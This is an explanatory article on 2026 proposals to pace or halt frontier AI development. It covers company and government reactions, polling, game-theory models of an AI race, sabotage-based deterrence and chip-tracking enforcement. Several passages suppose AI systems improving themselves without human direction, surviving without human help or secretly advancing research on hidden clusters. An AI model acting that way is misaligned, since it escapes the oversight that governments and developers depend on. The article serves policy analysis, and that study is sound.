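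Amodei made clear that none of the steps halts training. He described pacing as ensuring that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He hoped that slowing down might add a year or two before models reached critical capability levels. The evaluators could make a later halt easier by letting outsiders see whether a company had stopped, but Amodei did not propose empowering the evaluators to order a halt.

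### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would have to stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories | Time, after at least six months |
| *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) | Training above 10^27 operations, and running systems above a set speed | Companies under national laws, then an international agreement | No date |
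| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public buy-in |
| Data centre moratorium (2026) | Construction of AI data centres | Companies building in the US | National safeguards |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Does not apply |
| Three steps (September 2026) | Nothing, but capabilities would advance more slowly | Anthropic, then other companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | No date |
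| Sanders and Casar's pause (September 2026) | Development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | Developers in the US | A staffed department with clear rules |
| Sanders and Casar's ban (September 2026) | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Developers in the US, and others by agreement | Nothing |

The proposed compute limits differ widely. Aguirre's cap would allow a developer to train a model with 100 times as many operations as the Sanders and Casar threshold. MIRI's draft international agreement would set the limit at one-tenth of that threshold.

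The 2025 statement sets the hardest test for resuming work, because one company's safety case would not amount to a scientific consensus.

### How companies responded

Altman supported Amodei's September proposal but said that pacing does not mean stopping. He expected AI progress to remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring take time and money. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he wanted government, rather than any one company, to hold the tools for slowing AI and decide when to use them.

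OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, used stronger language a few days before Amodei's essay appeared, writing that OpenAI would support international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". This allows for a halt, but Lehane did not say what should trigger one.

Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reported that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also publicly supported Amodei. Musk had backed the six-month pause in 2023, then built a frontier AI company before backing the slowdown in 2026. In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become binding. That plan would restrict releases, so his support for pacing went further than his own proposal.

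Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. He thinks safety comes from giving many people their own powerful AI, because the alternative is a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. Meta's chief scientist, however, had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, also argued in July for spreading the technology, and said that open models help people defend against cyberattacks. Someone who fears concentrated power more than loss of control has a reason to oppose even a well-designed halt, since a few governments or companies would have to run it.

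Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele called Amodei's essay a sales pitch for the company's upcoming share offering. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, told companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" when a serious cyberattack could expose them to huge legal claims. He may be right about the motive, but fear of lawsuits can still lead a company to slow down.

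### How governments responded

#### The United States

The day after Amodei's essay, Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as "negative forces". Nine days later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and called AI a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Geo News reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, feared regulation could let China win.

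The administration then moved closer to the companies' position, accepting some of the checks that go with pacing, though it has not accepted limits on the speed of development. After the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence within days. In November, Amodei welcomed the hotline and noted that the Accord recommended something like his embedded evaluators.

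#### China

In 2025, two Chinese leaders also spoke about governing AI, without calling for a halt. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

By September 2026, according to media reports cited by Geo News, China was wary of any US attempt to impose its own rules. Amodei's plan gives it some reason to be. He wants the US to coordinate with China on safety, but also to tighten export controls on advanced chips so that companies outside China have room to slow down. China could easily see this as a plan to slow its companies more than American ones. China also encourages open models, which no government can recall.

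#### Britain

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

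Burnham started from the same worry as those campaigning for a halt, but none of the four subjects is a limit on training. The compact could later help bring about a halt if countries agreed on what losing control means and promised to act when it happens.

### The argument between pacing and halting

Much of the agreement among AI companies in 2026 is therefore about pacing. Sanders attacked this approach when he introduced his bill, saying that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not "just ease up on the gas pedal". He also thought it irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products if their own leaders admitted they were losing control. That objection has some force against Amodei, who warned that agents might take over the internet within a year but asked only for slower progress.

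Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, called "Pacing the Frontier" decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean the recent break-ins or the end of humanity. He saw no use in "security measures" against machines that had begun to improve themselves.

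Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it should be, because the ambiguity let people with different fears sign. His own position is between the two camps. At least before the Hugging Face attack, he thought it was too early to force every company to slow down. But he would require any company that failed adequate safety tests to pause frontier training until it passed them. Many supporters of pacing could accept a conditional halt like this, which applies to companies individually.

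Those who prefer pacing have two main objections to a halt. One is that competitors would continue. Casar said that people in the tech industry had objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement, and Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. The other is that a halt could give up AI's benefits for too long. viemccoy feared "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". This objection applies to the permanent ban in the Sanders bill, but much less to the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months. Amodei rejected the 2023 pause because he thought models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

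A company that slows down alone can also fall behind its competitors, though less quickly than one that stops, which is why the second and third of Amodei's steps involve other companies and countries. An agreement to limit the pace of development might even be harder to check than an agreement to stop, because inspectors would have to measure how fast capabilities were improving instead of only looking for forbidden training runs.

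Some groups that worry about superintelligence don't fully support either camp. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a US advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously, but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

### What the public would stop

Polls show that most Americans want AI development to slow down. The polls show less support for stopping it, and the result depends heavily on the question asked.

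In a survey from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 22% thought the pace was about right and 1% thought it was too slow. From 24 to 28 September, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 US adults a similar question about AI technology in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

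The overall share of people who thought AI was moving too fast barely differed between the two polls, although the public learned about the attack on Hugging Face in between. Among Republicans, the share was 66% in the first poll and 54% in the second. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown between the polls, which might explain some of the difference, but the pollsters also used different questions and samples.

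Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults published on 30 September, offered four options for what AI companies in the US should do. Thirty percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. A CBS News poll published on 18 September also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Such standards could amount to a halt if they required companies to prove they could control a system before training it, but respondents probably did not have that in mind.

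Support for stopping looks higher when the question is about superintelligence. FLI surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025, before it published its statement, and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. FLI was campaigning for a prohibition, and the 64% combines two different answers. The question also concerned a technology that does not exist yet, which may be easier to give up than the next version of a product people already use.

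Support for caution can remain high even when a poll mentions China. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 about eight in ten registered US voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But careful development is easy to support, since it doesn't commit anyone to stopping. A voter could also favour a worldwide halt and still reject Quinnipiac's "stop" option, which mentioned only companies in the US.

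When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Someone in the larger group could reasonably prefer restricting who may use AI over halting research, since the people they fear could do little with a model without access to it.

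## Whether stopping helps if others continue

A voter who would back a worldwide halt but not an American one probably accepts the common objection that if a careful developer stops, a less careful one will take the lead. Someone would then build the dangerous system anyway, a little later and with fewer precautions.

The lead among the top US companies could change within weeks. In late 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI released their best models within 23 days of one another, and their scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities were too close to rank them with confidence. A company that stops alone also risks its revenue and its investors' money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself.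 Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" even without considering China, because he said Elon Musk would never slow down. Three months later, Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, though supporting one is much easier than slowing down.

The stakes are higher between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, that a US-only moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

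### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether two rivals can stop together depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is. Some invented payoffs show why. Suppose first that developers A and B see no danger of losing control. If only one continues, it wins the race and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both continue, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 5. If both stop, each gets 6, because neither has to pay for a race or fear losing it. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

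| No danger | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A continues | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B stops, A gets 10 by continuing and 6 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 5 by continuing and 0 by stopping. The same holds for B, so each continues whatever the other does, and they get 5 each instead of the 6 each they would get if both stopped.

Now suppose both believe there is a 20% chance that the winner loses control of its system, which would give each of them a payoff of −30. The expected payoff from continuing alone is now 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

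| 20% danger | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | −6, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −6 | −2, −2 |

A still does better by continuing if B continues (−2 rather than −6), but now does better by stopping if B stops (6 rather than 2). This is an assurance game, in which each side stops if it is confident enough that the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call it a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that a race to superintelligence is one. With these payoffs, A does better by stopping when B stops only if the danger is above 10%. At 10%, continuing alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, the same as stopping together.

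Above a danger of 10%, the more dangerous the race looks, the less sure each side needs to be that the other will stop. At 12%, A should stop only if it is at least 85% sure that B will. At 20%, A needs to be 50% sure, and at 50%, only 14%.

Both sides have to believe in the danger for a mutual halt to work. If A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 5%, continuing alone is worth 8 to B, so B continues whatever A does. A can see this and continues too. A mutual halt therefore depends on the less worried side. A treaty with penalties may not change that, since Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment can alter the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

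Fear of a rival's victory can also make governments less willing to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the example with a 20% danger, suppose each government values a safe victory by its rival at −20 instead of 0. It would then need to be 75% sure that the rival would stop before stopping itself, up from 50%.

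### A model of two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) works out these conditions more formally. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with FLI, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can check the mathematics.

In the model, each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A pausing state avoids this risk and can still win, because a pause here means a temporary halt to make the technology as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

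If both states race or both pause, the one that is ahead wins with probability P, which depends on the size of its lead and on σ, a measure of uncertainty about the technology. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its chances, from 50% to 82% in an even contest with σ = 0.1.

A mutual moratorium serves each state's own interest if neither would gain by breaking it, which requires

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × P − 1

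where r is the 15% risk. This is the condition for the state that is behind. The leader's condition has 1 − P in place of P, so it is easier to meet. The laggard is harder to satisfy because it has more to gain from a sprint.

The model has separate conditions for pausing while the other state races. For a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these minimum values of C:

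| A state pauses if C is at least | Even contest | Leader has a 75% chance | Leader has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | 0.3 | Any cost |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Leader, if the laggard races | 8.9 | 3.9 | Any cost |
| Laggard, if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.8 | 17.7 |

When W = 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so C measures how much worse losing control is than being beaten, relative to the gap between winning and being beaten. A government that took extinction risk seriously would surely put C above 1.6. In an even contest, though, a mutual race remains stable until C reaches 8.9. Both states race below 1.6, and between the two figures they are in an assurance game, where they could end up either racing or pausing together.

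A leader with a 95% chance of winning does best to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing unless C is at least 3.9. The paper calls this "Subversion" because the leader's caution gives the laggard an opportunity. A smaller prize makes agreement easier. With W at 0.7, the threshold for a stable moratorium in an even contest drops from 1.6 to 0.8.

The model leaves out a good deal, as its authors acknowledge. The states choose only once, though real states could watch each other and change course. Both know who is ahead and agree on C. Each acts as a single person, without elections or companies lobbying. The model has only two states, and the authors expect that more would leave less room for a moratorium. It has no option between racing and pausing, although most proposals from AI companies in 2026 were for such an option. It also assumes that neither state can cheat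 in secret, which depends on verification.

Another limitation is that the 15% figure sets both the risk from racing and the speed gained by racing, so a state that goes faster must take more risk and can only reduce that risk by slowing down.

The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, and much of it is from the US and its allies: open letters, American polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's revoked executive order. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that leaders in Washington and Beijing both consider a loss of control far worse than defeat.

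### The case for stopping alone

A developer that stops without waiting for others removes one source of danger. How much this helps depends on which developer stops and how the others respond. Suppose the most careful of three companies has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other two have 6% each. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 13.4%.

If the most careful company stops, the total risk falls to 11.6%. But if its researchers and customers move to the other two, and the extra speed raises each one's risk from 6% to 7%, the total becomes 13.5%, slightly worse than at the start. If one of the less careful companies stops instead, and nobody else speeds up, the total falls to 7.9%. Stopping alone therefore helps most when the least careful developer does it, but that developer is probably the least willing to stop.

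A company that cares mainly about avoiding a catastrophe has a reason to stop if stopping reduces the total danger at all. A company that cares mainly about winning would need a much larger reduction. In the payoff table with a 20% danger, A would gain by stopping alone only if this cut the danger below about 7%.

Stopping also shows that a company means what it says. Giansiracusa did not think Anthropic's June statement was "a genuine call to slow down", and Scientific American noted that it came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Giving up months of progress would answer such doubts more convincingly than another essay. This signal can help in an assurance game, where rivals are willing to stop but don't trust each other, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival believes the signal and takes the lead.

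A halt might also influence governments. According to Axios, Anthropic's April disclosure of what Mythos could do jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. A leading company that stopped work and explained why would presumably get at least as much attention. However, Anthropic got that response without halting anything, and Trump dismissed the industry's warnings in September.

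The usual objection to stopping alone is that it mainly changes who leads. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. The objection is weak against a stop of a few weeks. OpenAI's summer pauses did not keep it from launching one of the strongest models in the world in September. The objection is much stronger against an open-ended halt. After a year, the halted company's models would be out of date, and many of its researchers might have left for companies still building new ones.

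### How long a US lead might last

If every US company stopped, the lead would pass to China, but not at once. Estimates of the gap vary widely. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, with an average of seven months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI evaluation centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April.

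Other measures suggest a smaller gap. Fortune (2026) reported that in March the best US model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. On the usual scale for such scores, people would prefer the US model about 56% of the time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap shrank from 15% early in the year to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the state-owned newspaper that China was two to three months behind.

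The gap looks wider in the skills that worry people most. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability in July, while top US models averaged 76.2%. A model can be nearly as good at conversation as its rival and still be much less dangerous. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

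The figures in months mostly measure how long ago US models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The relevant figure for a halt is how long China would take to reach the point where US companies stopped. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

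Restricted access to chips is the best reason to expect slower progress in China. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in November 2026, new US rules on overseas data centres and tighter blocks on distillation were delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects to take 12 months or more per model if it loses all its overseas computing. If all Chinese developers slowed by half, an eight-month gap would take 16 months to close.

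China can't quickly make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. On those figures, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. If China smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

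A US-wide halt of two or three months would therefore probably leave American companies level or ahead. After six months they might still have a small lead, and after a year they would probably have none unless the chip controls worked well. Chinese developers would also find it harder to pull ahead than to catch up, because once they had caught up they would have no newer US models to learn from. They would also have to decide whether to go past a point American companies had considered too dangerous. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier leaders and dozens of strong Chinese developers, so Beijing would have to restrain far more companies than Washington would.

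### Withholding a model instead

A company that restricts a release faces a milder form of the same problem. It loses sales and may lose customers to a rival, but it keeps the model and the research behind it, and can still use both. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale in April, and in June Scientific American still described the company as a front-runner. In the table without danger, a company that stopped while its rival continued saw its payoff fall from 5 to 0. If withholding a product lowers the payoff by 1, it falls only to 4.

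The loss from withholding models can grow, because revenue pays for future training. A company that withheld every model would eventually struggle to fund the next one. But withholding a model may protect a company's lead over foreign rivals, because they cannot distil a model they cannot use. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers have long relied on tactics that US companies and the US government are now blocking.

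A company can therefore restrict a release alone for much longer than it can stop research alone.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think states will restrain one another without a moratorium. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

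Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they model on nuclear deterrence. A state that sees a rival close to dominance has reason to fear it whether or not the rival can control its system. It would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible actions:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- secretly degrading training runs or stealing weights
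- openly attacking data centres or their power plants with computer code
- bombing them
- threatening things that have nothing to do with AI

They think this deterrence already exists, because data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Burying one deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and a rival could still attack it using hackers or insiders.

The threat of sabotage could work even on a state that sees no danger of losing control. In the table without danger, continuing alone is worth 10, and each side gets 6 by stopping. If successful sabotage would leave the project worth nothing, and the rival would succeed more than 40% of the time, the expected value of continuing falls below 6.

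The main objection is that a state might attack by mistake and start a war. In nuclear deterrence, states retaliate after a nuclear strike, which is easy to detect. Under MAIM, a state has to attack before its rival finishes the system, so it must judge from outside whether a project is about to become dangerous. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could not tell precisely how much the company's research had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. The state might bomb a data centre that was only running chatbots, or wait too long because the decisive advance was an algorithm that changed nothing visible from a satellite.

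Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of escalation. They want states to make clear in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities and prefer cyberattacks to bombs. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so they need not rely on spies alone. But those inspections would have to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, which is much the same problem inspectors would face under a moratorium.

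## How a halt on research could be enforced

A release is public, but a training run may take place in a building that looks like an ordinary warehouse. A researcher can also think of a better algorithm anywhere and test it on a few chips. A government that wants rivals to stop research therefore has to check on work they can hide.

Most proposals start with AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and preventing forbidden work on chips under supervision. MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 covers all three and also restricts research.

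### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would write the detailed rules, and either country could veto them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, which would give other countries a reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it does with nuclear non-proliferation.

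#### Limits on training

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 | Ban |
| Permitted runs above 10^22 | US and Chinese inspectors must approve them on site; only listed methods allowed |
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

The limit for older models is lower because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. Governments couldn't stop people from running those models but could try to prevent major upgrades.

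Anyone whose chips together have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

#### Finding and monitoring the chips

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, members would have 120 days to declare their clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Authorities would aim to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest clusters to take up to two years.

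Investigators would track existing chips using sales records, electricity data, satellite images, inspections and interviews with the people who build data centres. They would also have to look for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. New chips are easier to track, since only a few companies make the most advanced processors, their memory and the machines that print the chips.

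Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Training requires much more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so connecting the chips with slow cables could make training impractical while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

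#### What research would stop

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips, new ways of making them, and methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research.

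During a halt, people could still use existing models and develop AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or self-driving cars. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says ChatGPT could stay but "wouldn't change quite so often". It adds that better verification would reduce what people give up under a halt, because governments could safely permit more activities.

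#### What would happen to violators

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the country give up chips.

As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacking member would have to state publicly what would make it end the attack, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. It could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

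The Council needs consensus to order an inspection, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and letting any member act on credible evidence without the Council's prior approval. Enforcement between the two countries could therefore ultimately depend on the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Declared sites and resident inspectors would at least make a mistaken attack less likely.

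### Why a limit on compute weakens

A fixed cap on training computation becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a cap of 10^24 operations would permit the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years and 81 times as much after four.

Small clusters would become more dangerous at the same rate. At the start, sixteen H100s would need two years to match a 10^24-operation run. After two years of progress, they would need about 81 days, and after four years, about nine days. Soon after that, a run below 10^22 operations, which nobody would have to report, could match the largest run the agreement had originally allowed.

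Progress could also be faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, unreported runs would catch up with the original cap in about 14 months. A single discovery can cause a jump. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slower rate.

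Lowering the cap every year would deal with declared clusters, but each year inspectors would also have to find hidden clusters a third the size of those they had to find the year before. Eventually, an ordinary home computer might be enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The number of chips can grow during a halt too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which growing compute lets a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving other countries less time to respond. In one example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. If both sides carry out matching safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the example, but the shrinking response time is a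 good reason to limit chip production during a long halt. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council do this.

### Whether governments could restrict algorithm research

A ban on algorithm research, if governments could enforce it, would keep the compute cap effective for longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview many of them and notice if a group suddenly left for an unknown employer.

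Researchers' experiments would be harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft would let anyone own twice that much computing power without declaring it, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

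A group doing research in secret would still have trouble using its discoveries. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the group would eventually need a big cluster to test them. Inspectors at declared clusters could review the training code and reject any unfamiliar method. Inspections would not stop a group with its own large hidden cluster, but they would keep new methods off most of the world's computing power.

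Most researchers would probably obey the law, and investors would leave. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate assumes that people do the research, but a capable model could do it on a hidden cluster, with no researchers to interview and no colleagues to report it. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers instruct their models not to help speed up AI research, though this would work only if users couldn't remove the instruction.

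#### Free inquiry

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Under US law, information about how to make nuclear weapons is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out. It is unclear whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, that was about to publish what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

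A ban on AI research would also affect far more ordinary work than a ban on bomb designs. Much of computer science is done in public, and researchers often share their code before a project is finished. Some of them would have to start submitting plans and results for review.

#### Vagueness

The draft restricts work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). It is often hard to tell in advance whether a project will do this. For example, medical AI is a permitted field, but a way to train a medical model on much less data might also improve general-purpose models.

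Researchers could ask the technical body for a ruling. If waiting would be dangerous, its director could change the boundary immediately for up to 30 days. Governments would need that speed to respond to an unexpected discovery, but it would be unfair to punish people for work that was legal when they began it.

#### Secrecy and surveillance

Violators could use a detailed public list of forbidden methods to learn which ideas were promising, but if the list were secret, honest researchers would not know which methods to avoid. Inspectors would also see companies' code and data, and some of the inspectors would work for a rival government.

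Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The risk varies a lot between methods. Software that records everything researchers do on their work computers is much riskier than a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which is fairly harmless.

Scher and colleagues reply that not halting could concentrate power even more, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten people, might become impossible to remove. This argument is strong if superintelligence is coming soon, but someone who expects it to take many decades would have much less reason to accept the surveillance now.

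### The "pause button" proposal

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a plan that relies much more on the chips themselves. Chips would have a built-in limit on computation, need a licence to keep working, or connect only in fixed groups. Governments would also keep a register of chips, check the identity of buyers, and control exports and production.

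Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's limit. Their cap would allow a model like DeepSeek-R1, which MIRI's would prohibit. To keep up with better algorithms, an expert panel would lower the cap whenever a model achieved the same test results with less computation. The plan's main mechanisms all apply to chips and the people who buy them, so algorithm research could continue.

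That would be much less intrusive than MIRI's plan, but hidden clusters would grow more dangerous as the research went on. Koopmanschap and Barten later compared eight proposals and found that this one had no measures for detecting hidden chips. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also lacked them. Chips with built-in limits would help in the long run, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that they are not ready, and millions of chips without those limits are already in use.

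### How governments could lose the ability to stop

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett of MIRI describes 15 developments that would make a future halt harder and judges whether governments could reverse them.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less training compute; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can survive without human help |
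| Difficult | Untracked chips; chip production in too many places; training across scattered sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power between countries |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to punish violators |

Barnett's category of dangerous models includes those that could greatly speed up the development of other dangerous models. It is much harder to contain such a model than to prevent it from being built. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but someone with a copy can run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that all of them have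 been deleted.

This may already be a problem for MIRI's plan to leave existing models in use. In their draft, Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough at research to advance superintelligence much. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this had changed by autumn 2026. A halt that let companies keep running their best models would now probably need inspectors to check whether those models were doing AI research, which is harder than checking whether a company is training a new one.

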